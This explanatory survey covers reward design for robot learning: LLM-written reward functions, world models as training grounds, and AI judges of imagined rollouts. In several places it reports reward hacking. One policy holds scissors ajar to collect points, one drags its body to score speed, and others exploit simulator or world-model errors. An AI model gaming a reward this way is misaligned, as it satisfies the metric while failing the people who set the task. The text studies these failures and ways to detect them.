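Many rewards depend on a test that decides whether an attempt succeeded or when an episode should end. The test can be wrong even if the designer's goal is clear and the robot's sensors are good. Suppose a gripper earns 1 point whenever a block is 5 centimetres above the table at the end of an episode. A firm grasp works 80 percent of the time, both in simulation and on hardware. Wedging the block against one finger works only 30 percent of the time on the robot, but training selects it because it passes the test 95 percent of the time in simulation, where the surfaces don't slip properly.

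A success test can also do harm by rejecting good attempts. If it marks a firm grasp as a failure whenever the block tilts, the robot may never learn the grasp that works. The rejected attempts look like ordinary failures in the training data, so the engineer may not notice that the test is at fault.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe conditions that can cause such errors but don't report a measured case. Simulators often replace detailed shapes with simpler ones and check for contact only at intervals. Tests for ending an episode may rely on exact collision data that a real robot doesn't have. A simulated arm can therefore pass close to its own body without registering a collision, even though a cable or cover on the physical arm would catch.

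An engineer could require the gripper to keep the block up for several seconds while the arm shakes. That would remove much of the wedge's advantage if the simulated block can slip at all. If it can't, the engineer has to fix the contact physics or label attempts on the physical robot.

A test of average performance alone can pass a policy that damages hardware. Zhao and colleagues therefore run the same scripted commands in each test and measure how well the robot follows them, how jerkily it moves, and whether it violates joint limits. They repeat the tests in a second simulator, since a policy that exploits an error in one may fail in the other. They also let engineers move a simulated robot by hand and watch how each reward term changes, which can expose a reversed joint or a faulty term before training starts.

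These checks can still miss an error that both simulators share. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend measuring how well simulated scores predict real ones across several policies. Suppose three policies succeed 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time in simulation, but 60, 50 and 40 percent on the robot. The correlation is −1, so the policies that do better in simulation do worse on the robot. An engineer who tested only the policy with the best simulated score would see a 40 percent success rate, and might spend weeks adjusting the reward weights instead of checking whether simulated scores predict real ones. Systems such as DrEureka automate part of this tuning by having a language model propose both the reward and the randomization ranges.

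## Can language models write reward functions that work on real robots?

Tuning a reward mostly involves editing code, training a policy and reading the results, all of which a language model can do. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error. The paper's system, Eureka, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to do this work.

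Language models have since written rewards for real legged robots, robot arms and robot hands, and some of the resulting policies did better than those trained on rewards written by experts. But a policy trained with a reward from Eureka ran well in simulation, and when it was tried on a real four-legged robot, the robot fell on its face at the starting line.

### Eureka's loop

Eureka works in rounds:

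1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, which lists the variables a reward can use, such as fingertip positions.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. PPO trains a policy in simulation on each one.
4. A fixed *task score*, which GPT-4 doesn't write, measures how well each policy does the task.
5. GPT-4 gets back the best reward, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

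Ma and colleagues generated 400 reward functions per task, in five separate runs of five rounds each. Each function gives in-the-moment scores, but they chose which functions to keep based on outcomes in simulation.

The record of individual reward terms partly helps GPT-4 with credit assignment. If one term hardly changes during training, for instance, the policy isn't learning from it and GPT-4 can rewrite it. When GPT-4 was given only the task score, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

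Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks. Some of that advantage may come from the number of attempts, since Eureka could test 400 rewards on the same score used in the comparison.

In another test, a person replaced the automatic record with written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower, so a loop that selects for speed would have rejected it, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred its gait.

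### The best simulated score can pick the worst reward

The simulated copy of the running robot described earlier never falls. Any penalty on speed makes it slower, so a loop that keeps the fastest policy will drop the penalty. The loop will also drop other regularization terms, such as those on torque or jerky motion, unless they help the policy learn the task.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward functions written by GPT-4 on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that was supposed to run at 2 metres per second. GPT-4 wrote one reward function from a plain description of the task and another from a prompt that also asked for safe, steady motion.

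| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Task only (Eureka) | 1.83 | 0.0 |
| Task and safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |

The task score at each step was exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25), where v is the speed. A steady 1.83 metres per second scores 0.89 and a steady 1.70 scores 0.70, so a loop that compared the two reward functions by this score would choose the one that produced the higher speed, which fails on hardware. In simulation, the robot trained with it had learned to drag three feet and a hip along the ground.

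### How DrEureka works

DrEureka adds the safety instruction and then has GPT-4 set up the domain randomization too:

1. The prompt tells GPT-4 that the policy will run on a real robot. It asks for a level torso at a height of 34 centimetres, smooth leg motion, and joints that stay within their limits. Eureka's loop then produces a reward and a first policy.
2. A program changes one physical parameter of the simulator at a time, such as friction, and runs the first policy. It notes the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
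3. GPT-4 reads these ranges, chooses which parameters to randomize and picks a narrower range for each. It does this 16 times.
4. PPO trains new policies under each of the 16 configurations, all with the same reward.

The safety instruction changes which rewards GPT-4 proposes, but the loop still keeps whichever one scores best in simulation. If some of the 16 proposals have weak safety terms, the loop probably still favors them.

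DrEureka's final reward helps here because it multiplies five factors, for speed, torso height, upright posture, joint limits and smoothness. Eureka's reward added points for speed and subtracted small penalties, so extra speed could make up for bad posture. With DrEureka's reward, a robot whose torso sinks by 10 centimetres loses 39 percent of the whole reward, as much as it would lose by running at 1.5 metres per second instead of 2. If any joint exceeds its limit, the reward for that step is zero.

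People gave GPT-4 the torso height and the other requirements in the prompt. For a later task, the prompt also included a suggested weight for the torque penalty. DrEureka saves the engineer from having to balance the reward terms, but someone still has to know what a safe gait looks like.

The parameter search uses no data from the robot either. It tests which floors the first policy can handle in simulation, and these may not be the floors the robot will encounter. GPT-4 then uses general knowledge to choose a range of likely conditions. For example, the policy tolerated friction values from 0 to 10, and in one configuration GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5, with a comment about tiles, grass and dirt.

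### Was it the reward or the randomization?

Ma and colleagues ran the policies on a 5-metre track:

| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full tolerated ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within tolerated ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
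| DrEureka | GPT-4, without tolerated ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Eureka's 0.0 and DrEureka's 1.21 both come from policies trained without randomization, so the difference comes from the reward. This is good evidence that the choice of reward can determine whether a policy transfers at all.

DrEureka's advantage over the human design seems to come mostly from the randomization ranges, though. With human-designed ranges, the two rewards produced similar speeds of 1.35 and 1.32 metres per second. Speed rose to 1.66 only when GPT-4 chose the ranges as well as the reward.

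The average of 1.66 is also fairer to use than the best policy's 1.83. The 16 policies were trained under different physics, so their simulated scores weren't comparable, and the researchers had to run all of them on the robot to find the best. Even the comparison between 1.66 and the human-designed configuration's speed is somewhat uncertain, because each configuration had only three training runs. The human-designed configuration's speed has a standard deviation of 0.44, so with three results its standard error would be about 0.25, not much less than the 0.34 gap between the two speeds.

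When GPT-4 chose ranges without seeing what the first policy could tolerate, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous. Many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. The researchers counted these as 0 metres per second, so the average of 0.09 means that the remaining policy ran at about 1.4. GPT-4 evidently can't guess usable ranges reliably from general knowledge. (The failure also suggests that it hadn't memorized the human-designed ranges, which were available in open-source code.)

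Two older methods searched for good ranges by repeatedly testing policies on the real robot. Even when they started from the tolerated ranges, they reached only 1.46 and 1.28 metres per second. They took 10 and 20 hours, while DrEureka took 3.

### A cube and a yoga ball

Ma and colleagues also used DrEureka to train a robot hand to turn a cube for 20 seconds without seeing it. The human-designed policy turned the cube 3.24 radians, about half a turn, while DrEureka's policies turned it 4.67 radians on average and 9.39 at best. The best result is nearly three times the human-designed policy's, or 190 percent more, not "nearly 300% more" as the paper states. But the average DrEureka policy was less reliable, holding the cube for 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

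The researchers also had the Go1 balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing design to copy. The simulator could only model a rigid ball, so they told GPT-4 in the prompt that the real one was hollow and bouncy and asked it to allow for this. The robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, compared with 10.7 seconds in the simulator, where it was pushed and the physics varied. It once stayed on for more than four minutes outdoors with its speed limited.

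In the lab, a person held the robot on a horizontal leash to keep it from wandering off. The simulation modeled the motors with a network trained on recordings of real ones, so the result wasn't due only to the reward and the randomization. The yoga ball experiment shows that DrEureka can handle a new task, but it had no human design for comparison, so an engineer might have done as well.

### A hand that can feel

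*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied Eureka's loop to a four-fingered Allegro hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand has to rotate an object around three axes without resting it on the palm, sometimes while the palm faces down. The simulator provides more than 70 variables, compared with about 10 in Eureka's examples. With Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models produced a reward that worked.

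Two changes corrected this. Eureka had added a fixed bonus for success to whatever reward the model wrote, and the bonus could be far too large or too small for that reward. Field and colleagues let the model scale both the bonus and a penalty for failure. They also listed every variable's name and type in the prompt, which cut down on code that didn't run.

The researchers used the winning rewards to train teacher policies, then used the teachers to train student policies that relied only on touch and joint sensors. They tested the students on ten household objects. In the table, the simulated results are for the teachers and the real-world results are for the students. Each attempt lasted at most 30 seconds.

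| Who wrote the reward | Simulated rotations | Real rotations | Simulated time (s) | Real time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.92 | 0.99 | 27.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 1.18 | 24.4 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 1.28 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 1.37 | 22.9 | 25.1 |

On hardware, policies trained with reward functions from each of the three language models beat the policy trained with the experts' reward function. The language models' reward functions were also much shorter, with Gemini's using 7 variables compared with the experts' 66. The experts' policy still did slightly better than the others when the palm faced up and the object turned around one particular axis.

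The times are in exactly the opposite order on the robot. The experts' policy held its object longest of the four in simulation and lost it soonest in reality. Field and colleagues suspect that the simulated touch signals were too abrupt, which put fast, sensitive policies at a disadvantage, while the smoother signals from real sensors let those policies detect a slip and recover. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and some of the reversal may have occurred because the students are different policies from their teachers.

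### Automating the rest of the work

In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents do most of the work around the reward as well as writing the reward itself. The agents install the simulator, build the task, write the reward and tune the learning algorithm. Each stage has to pass an automatic check before the next begins. One check sends random commands to a simulated arm and tests whether the arm ends up where the commands should have put it.

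People still help with the transfer to hardware. They supply recordings of the real robot, which HARBOR uses to fit the simulator's physics, and they give feedback on the randomization.

Li and colleagues had HARBOR set up the same four tasks in four simulators, then tried each policy ten times on real robots. The table shows success rates in percent, first in simulation and then in reality.

| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
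|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 89 → 50 | 94 → 60 | 94 → 60 | 22 → 10 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 94 → 60 | 65 → 40 | 78 → 40 | 12 → 0 |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100 → 80 | 100 → 80 | 94 → 80 | 100 → 20 |
| Grasp with a many-jointed hand | 97 → 90 | 93 → 70 | 97 → 70 | 0 → 0 |

No policy did better on the robot than in simulation. The box is the most worrying case because the simulated scores gave no sign that one policy would do much worse than the others. Three policies had perfect scores in simulation, but on the robot two of them succeeded in eight of ten trials and the third in only two. Ten trials is a small sample (eight successes fit a true rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent), but a gap between eight and two is unlikely to be luck. Li and colleagues report that HARBOR had trouble finding physical parameters that gave stable control in MJLab, which may explain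 the third policy's failure.

HARBOR also beat Eureka in simulation. Eureka never succeeded at stacking or the drawer task, but it did almost as well as HARBOR on the other two tasks. Both systems used the same Opus language model, which is much newer than the GPT-4 of 2023, so a better model wasn't enough to make the original loop work on long tasks. HARBOR's agents could examine what the simulated robot did, while Eureka's loop returned only numbers. HARBOR also came with rules of thumb written by people, which helped it write a stacking reward that counts each stage only after the robot has finished the previous one. The comparison therefore partly measures how useful those rules are.

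### Results vary a lot between attempts

Field and colleagues found that language models differed much more in how often they wrote a usable reward than in how good their best one was. They used their improved prompt to generate 100 rewards with each model. The hand got past more than one rotation target with 84 percent of GPT-4o's rewards, 31 percent of Gemini's, 28 percent of o3-mini's, 16 percent of DeepSeek-R1's and 10 percent of Llama 3.1's. After full training, the best reward from each model gave between 5.1 and 5.5 rotations.

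Repeating the training made little difference. When the researchers trained with GPT-4o's best reward function five times, the average was 5.34 rotations and the best was 5.46. So most of the variation comes from differences between the reward functions the language model writes.

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted how often Eureka's rewards failed on 20 simulated hand tasks. With 21.2 percent of the rewards, the policy learned nothing useful, and another 10.4 percent led to reward hacking. In one case, a language model added points for how far a pair of scissors was open, and the policy collected points by holding them slightly open instead of finishing the task.

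In simulation, failed rewards matter little, because at least one of the 16 in each round will usually work. Failures are harder to weed out on hardware. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that DrEureka has no way to choose among its 16 policies before deployment, and the results with the box suggest that success rates in simulation can't always be used to make that choice.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid bad reward terms in the first place. In simulated tasks, they vary the weight of each term, train a policy for every set of weights and record how well it does. From these results and recordings of the motion, they build a graph of which terms cause success. They call the graph a causal reward world model, but a policy can't train inside it. A language model then reads the graph and gives zero weight to any term with no causal path to success.

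On six new simulated tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 85 percent of the time on average, without any rounds of feedback. The success rate was 9 percent when the language model had to guess the graph itself. But building the graph requires training many policies beforehand.

### Testing a reward on recorded attempts

Yang and colleagues also checked their rewards against recordings of a physical two-armed robot, which people rather than a policy operated by remote control. They recorded 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks: picking up a cube, lifting a pot and opening scissors. The researchers calculated the average reward per time step for each recording.

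Pairing every success with every failure gives 625 pairs per task. The test measures how often the success gets the higher average, so a reward that assigned points at random would score about 50 percent.

| Reward | Cube | Pot | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Language model with causal graph | 99.6% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

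With only 50 recordings per task, random scoring would often land 8 points above or below 50 percent, so even the 62.5 percent for the cube is weak evidence of any skill. The rewards written with the graph clearly distinguish success from failure on real data. The test is quick, puts no untrained policy on the robot, and can rule out a reward that isn't worth training on because it doesn't separate a lifted pot from a dropped one.

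Passing the test is a much weaker result, and Yang and colleagues overstate it when they conclude that their rewards remain "valid on physical hardware". A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else would score 100 percent on the test, but it might be too sparse for a policy to learn from.

Averaging over time can also hide a fault in the reward function. Suppose a successful attempt takes 5 seconds and earns 1 point per second, while a failed one hovers near the cube for 20 seconds and earns 0.8 points per second. The success has the higher average, so the reward function passes a check based on averages. But an agent maximizes the total, and hovering earns 16 points while succeeding earns 5.

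The recordings also contain only what people did. A person trying to open a pair of scissors doesn't hold them slightly ajar to collect points, so the test can miss a hack that a trained policy would find. It also doesn't show how the reward would affect the motors, because a human operator has no reason to exploit a simulator's physics. Eureka's reward for the running robot would probably have passed a test like this, since it gives more points for a steady run at 2 metres per second than for a fall.

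## Is a learned world model a better training ground for robots than a physics simulator?

Eureka, DrEureka and HARBOR all train policies in a physics simulator, so a person or a software agent has to rebuild every scene with the right shapes, weights and friction. This is manageable for a robot on flat ground but takes much more work for an arm in a cluttered kitchen, and the rendered images still differ from what the robot's camera records. A world model trained on robot videos needs only a photograph of the kitchen and an instruction.

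Training in such a model works like this:

1. The policy receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the eggplant in the sink", and outputs the next few arm movements.
2. The world model predicts the camera frames that would follow.
3. The policy receives the latest predicted frame and outputs more movements, and so on until the rollout ends.
4. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, looks at the predicted video and returns 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
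5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often GRPO, makes the movements from successful rollouts more likely.

The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that has already learned to imitate recorded demonstrations. It needs this earlier training because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail.

### World-Gymnast on a real arm

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of training with training in a physics simulator, testing both on real hardware. They started with OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA they had fine-tuned on demonstrations with a WidowX robot arm. The world model was a video generator with about 600 million parameters, trained on recordings from many kinds of robots. Each rollout lasted up to 40 steps, and GRPO compared eight rollouts of the same task. GPT-4o judged the videos, with a warning in its prompt that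 they came from a prediction model and might contain artifacts. Training took one to two days on four graphics cards.

The researchers also trained the base policy in SIMPLER, a physics simulator with replicas of the WidowX's surroundings. They then tested the policies on AutoEval, a public facility where real WidowX arms attempt tasks and reset the scene automatically. The table gives success rates in percent, from 50 attempts per task.

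| Task | Base policy | More imitation | SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |
| Average | 28.5 | 29 | 45 | 67.5 |

For the "more imitation" column, the researchers ran the base policy in the same world model for as many steps as World-Gymnast used. They kept the rollouts that a vision-language model judged successful and trained the policy to imitate them, along with the original demonstrations. The extra imitation hardly changed the average, so training on imagined data doesn't by itself explain World-Gymnast's improvement. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed rollouts, and it collects new rollouts as the policy changes.

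### Different training grounds, different rewards

The comparison with SIMPLER is harder to interpret because the two policies were also trained with different rewards. In SIMPLER, the base policy rarely completed any task except closing the drawer, so a reward of 1 or 0 left too few successes for GRPO to compare with failures. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave the SIMPLER policy 0.1 points at each step for each of five conditions it met, such as grasping or lifting the object, and 1 point for success.

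Adding these points up over a rollout can reward the wrong behaviour. An arm that meets all five conditions while holding the eggplant in the air collects 0.5 points per step, or 5 points in ten steps. The researchers don't report that the policy learned to do this, but it could earn more points by delaying putting the eggplant down. SIMPLER also did better than World-Gymnast on the one task where the base policy could already earn the reward for success. Some of World-Gymnast's advantage may therefore come from its simpler reward.

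The need for a different reward comes partly from the simulator. The base policy had learned from real camera images, which the world model's frames resemble. In that model, the policy succeeded in 58 percent of rollouts on a related set of tasks. At that rate, all eight rollouts in a group would have the same result only about 1 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent at a success rate of 2 percent.

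SIMPLER also had an advantage, because its policy trained on replicas of all four test tasks, while World-Gymnast's reinforcement learning included none of them. This makes the eggplant results more impressive.

The gap between World-Gymnast and SIMPLER is about three standard errors or more on three of the tasks, but SIMPLER's lead on closing the drawer is only about 1.5 standard errors. These standard errors come from repeated tests of the same policies, so they don't measure how much the results would differ after a second training run. The four tasks are also a small sample of what a robot arm might have to do, since they consist of two opposite tasks in each of two scenes.

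World-Gymnast's policy closed the drawer in 100 percent of real attempts after further training on imagined rollouts that started from images of the test scenes, though it generally got worse at other tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers updated the world model with about 100 real attempts per task, and the policy they then trained in it closed the drawer 95 percent of the time. Both results beat SIMPLER's 74 percent, but they cover only this task.

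*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also compared a world model with a physics simulator, ManiSkill, but tested the policies in ManiSkill instead of on a robot. The system uses two world models. One predicts the frames that follow from the policy's actions, and the other generates a picture of the finished task from the instruction. The policy receives reward as the predicted frames come to resemble that picture, plus a bonus when the first model predicts that the task is done.

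An OpenVLA policy trained in the world model picked up and placed objects 95.5 percent of the time in familiar scenes and 84.1 percent in new ones. The rates for a policy trained in ManiSkill, a physics simulator, were 92.5 and 54.5 percent. But the policy trained in the world model had practised in many scenes, while the other had practised in only one. All the recordings for the world model came from ManiSkill, so the simulator could have supplied the extra scenes directly. The result is therefore better evidence that varied practice helps than that a learned world model is a better training ground.

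### A world model trained without falls

Recordings of a robot arm usually include some dropped objects, but recordings of a good walking robot may include no falls, in which case the world model has no examples of falling to learn from.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports an audit, completed in November 2026, of the Robotic World Model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model predicts 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed, instead of video. Policies train on rollouts that the model generates, each lasting 100 steps, or two seconds. In an earlier follow-up, the model's developers had transferred policies from such a model to hardware.

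Singh rebuilt the network, checked that its outputs matched the released code exactly, and trained it on the only recording the developers had released, which contains 200 seconds of flawless walking. That gave Singh about 8,000 transitions for training, compared with the 6 million the developers report for the original.

In the rebuilt world models, at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2 percent) ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a physics simulator, they fell in all 80 episodes.

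"Physics" here means Singh's hand-built model of the robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The audit used no hardware, and even the recording of flawless walking came from a simulator. The MuJoCo model seems reasonable, because the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there. But we can't tell from the audit how often any of these policies would fall on a real ANYmal.

It does show an advantage of physics simulators. MuJoCo computes falls from gravity and contact, even if no robot has fallen in it before. The rebuilt models learned from data that contained no falls. When Singh gave them the true movements leading up to a fall in MuJoCo, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases.

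The developers' released world model did better. One policy trained in it fell in 10 percent of episodes in a pilot, and two in the main study fell in 37 percent. These policies had only 500 training updates, the most that Singh's laptop could handle, so they were less fully trained than the developers' own. The released model was unreliable about falls too, and missed all eight that Singh tested it on.

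The rebuilt models gave their policies higher imagined returns (3.79 to 5.13) than the released model gave its own policy (2.07). An engineer who chose the policy with the highest imagined return would have chosen one that always fell. The failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the developers' policy did, into states where no data supported the models' predictions.

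### Penalties for uncertainty

In a follow-up, the developers tried to prevent this by using an ensemble of five predictors and penalizing disagreement among them. Singh found that disagreement among the released model's predictors ranked its errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. But the predictors were far overconfident. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when about 68 percent should have.

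The mismatch also grows during a rollout. Covering 68 percent of outcomes would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps, so no single penalty weight can correct both.

A penalty for disagreement can also create a problem. Singh trained another world model on 6 million transitions from MuJoCo, and the policy trained in it learned to end its imagined episodes early because the penalty was larger than any reward for walking. The average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in training the world model, such as making only about a tenth of one pass through the data. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that more data would help.

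### Better predictions, worse walking

Improving a world model's prediction accuracy does not guarantee better policies. Singh fine-tuned the released model on MuJoCo data and saved 18 slightly different copies. All 18 predicted the robot's motion in MuJoCo better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk well in MuJoCo. Twenty fine-tuning steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure.

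This may be partly because small one-step errors can still compound, and only two of the 18 copies were better than the original at 100 steps. But the error at 100 steps wasn't a reliable guide to which copies were good training grounds either.

The best test was to run a policy known to walk inside each world model. How well the policy followed its speed commands there correlated at 0.79 with how well newly trained policies walked in MuJoCo. Low disagreement among the five predictors during the same test was a slightly better guide, with a correlation of 0.84. However, all the models descended from the released one, so the test may mostly measure how far fine-tuning had moved them from it. A team building its first world model may also have no trusted policy to use.

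### Three ways to contain hallucinations

Researchers who train policies on generated video call a plausible but wrong prediction a *hallucination*. In an example from *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the video shows a successful grasp, but the arm fails when it carries out the same actions in reality. Training on such videos rewards the policy for movements that don't work.

WoVR starts some imagined rollouts from recorded frames near the difficult part of a task, especially frames where the current policy tends to fail. As in MBPO, this leaves fewer steps in which the world model's errors can build up. An arm that needs 100 steps to reach a cup and 20 to grasp it can practise the grasp without the world model first predicting the reach.

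WoVR also updates the world model when the policy changes. It trains the world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, improves the policy inside the world model, then collects 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and trains the world model on those too. It makes this update only once or so, whereas most model-based methods update the model continually.

The WoVR experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, in place of the real world. Each method could use 2,500 attempts in LIBERO per group of tasks. The starting policy, trained on one demonstration of each task, had an average success rate of 40.5 percent. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO raised this to 44.6 percent. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a world model without WoVR's safeguards, reached 50.9 percent, and WoVR reached 69.5 percent.

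With only 2,500 attempts, a world model was therefore more useful than direct practice, even though direct practice contained no prediction errors. That limit is realistic for a physical robot, but an engineer with a simulator can usually run far more attempts. The result therefore doesn't make a world model better than a physics simulator in general.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reduce the reward for suspicious video instead of discarding it. They have the world model predict the results of recorded actions, compare its predictions with the recorded frames, and train another network to estimate how badly a prediction has gone wrong. During policy training, the reward R for each short section of video becomes

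(1 − αH) · R

where H is the estimated hallucination between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If H is 0.5 and α is 0.3, a success earns 0.85 points instead of 1. A failure still earns 0, so the method can't restore the reward for a good movement that the world model wrongly shows failing.

The researchers checked the estimates against human labels for 50 sections of video. In 94 percent of pairs of one hallucinated and one accurate section, the network gave the hallucinated one the higher score. A measure of image quality alone, which can miss a hallucination that looks sharp, did so in only 31 percent of pairs, worse than guessing.

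HaWMPO was also tested on a physical G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. In 20 attempts per task, the base policy succeeded 75 percent of the time with the tissue and 60 percent with the headphones, WoVR 80 and 65 percent, and HaWMPO 85 and 75 percent. WoVR was run without its second round of world-model training. Across both tasks, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and the base policy in 27, a difference that could easily be chance.

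*DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model that learns the policy, the world model and the value function together, and it relies on short rollouts from real observations. The world model predicts only the camera image and joint positions at the end of each sequence of actions, skipping the frames in between. A prediction takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for the fastest alternative the researchers tested.

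Practising in the learned world model raised the success rate on eight simulated tasks only from 65.5 to 67.75 percent, or 27 more successes in 1,200 attempts. Most of the gain came from tasks that need two arms. VLA-MBPO also uses short rollouts, but its success rate collapsed in the same tests when the researchers used its original settings, so short rollouts evidently don't guarantee progress.

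DexWAC's results on real robots look better. It succeeded in 50 percent of attempts to move an egg and 100 percent of attempts to extract a cup from a stack, compared with 20 and 70 percent for π0.5, a large pretrained VLA. But Liu and colleagues tested the policy before it had practised in imagination, so these results don't measure the value of that practice.

### What real robots have gained so far

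Other systems use the world model alongside real data or as a source of feedback. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 percent. Successful attempts after this training also involved less hesitation and correction.

The table gives average success on real robots before and after training with a world model, for the studies that measured both. The robots and tasks differ between studies, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

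| Study | Real tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 4 | 28.5% | 67.5% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, with WoVR | 2 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, with HaWMPO | 2 | 67.5% | 80.0% |

World models clearly can improve real robots, but only the first row comes with a comparison against a physics simulator.

*WorldSample* (2026) keeps the robot practising in the real world and uses a world model to get more training data from each attempt. It reports higher final success than its baselines with less real practice. Two of them, WMPO and VLAW, did much worse on the hardest of five real tasks than on average. WMPO's success rate was 23 percent on that task and 69 percent across all five, while VLAW's was 32 percent and 64 percent. The pretrained world model predicted the target robot's camera images poorly until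 the researchers adapted it to that robot.

### When both the video and the verdict are wrong

A vision-language model that judges imagined rollouts has only the generated video to go on, not what the robot would really have done. If the world model shows a cup sticking to the gripper when it should have slipped, the judge will label the rollout a success even if it interprets the video perfectly. Misreading unclear videos can make the problem much worse.

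Suppose a policy can grasp a cup firmly, which in reality works 60 percent of the time, or pinch its rim, which works 10 percent of the time. The world model shows firm grasps succeeding at the correct rate but pinches succeeding 40 percent of the time. The judge labels every success correctly, but it also passes 5 percent of failed firm grasps, where the cup visibly drops, and half of failed pinches, where the fingers hide the gap.

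| | Firm grasp | Pinch |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 10% |
| Score with only the world model's error | 60% | 40% |
| Score with only the judge's errors | 62% | 55% |
| Score with both | 62% | 70% |

The policy would still learn the firm grasp if only one network made errors, but it learns to pinch when both do. An engineer who tested the world model with a perfect judge and tested the judge on real video could conclude that neither network's errors mattered.

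HaWMPO's extra network could help here. With α at 0.3, if the network gave the pinch videos a hallucination score of 0.8 and the firm-grasp videos 0.1, the pinch's score would fall to 53 percent and the firm grasp's to 60 percent. But the network learns from the world model's errors on recorded actions, so it may miss errors on movements that the recordings don't contain.

Warning GPT-4o about artifacts involves a similar tradeoff. If a cup jumps into the gripper between two frames, GPT-4o may treat the jump as an artifact and count the attempt as a success, even though the real cup would have stayed on the table. Without the warning, it might reject good attempts because of harmless blur.

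False successes do the most damage on tasks that the policy can't yet do. Suppose every rollout fails, but 5 percent are mistakenly scored as successes. About a third of groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one false success. World-Gymnast discards groups in which every rollout has the same score, so all the training on that task would come from groups with a false success.

Testing the finished policy in the same world model with the same kind of judge can't reveal whether it learned to exploit the model's errors. Sharma and colleagues report that adding distracting objects to the starting images raised success from 74 to 78 percent, and that adding new instructions raised it to 81 percent. Both gains were measured in the world model, so they could include better exploitation of its errors as well as better control. The researchers warn that policies may exploit hallucinated physics,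 and recommend careful checks before using them where safety matters.

*WoVR+* (2026), the successor to WoVR, argues that existing methods address the reliability of training in a world model only partly or not at all. Updating the world model with real attempts, as WoVR and World-Gymnast do, can teach it that a pinched cup slips. But the judge still passes half of the failed pinches unless someone also checks its verdicts against what happened to the cup.

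## How can a physical robot be rewarded without a simulator?

A simulator can reward a robot for opening a drawer because it stores the drawer's position as a number. A physical robot has cameras and joint sensors, and neither measures the drawer's position directly. Someone also has to close the drawer before the next attempt, whereas a simulator resets it instantly. World-Gymnast avoids the physical reset by practising in generated video, but it still needs a judge model to decide whether the drawer opened.

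On a physical robot, the reward can come from an added sensor, a classifier trained on labelled images, a person, or a vision-language model given a video of the attempt.

### Sensors and success classifiers

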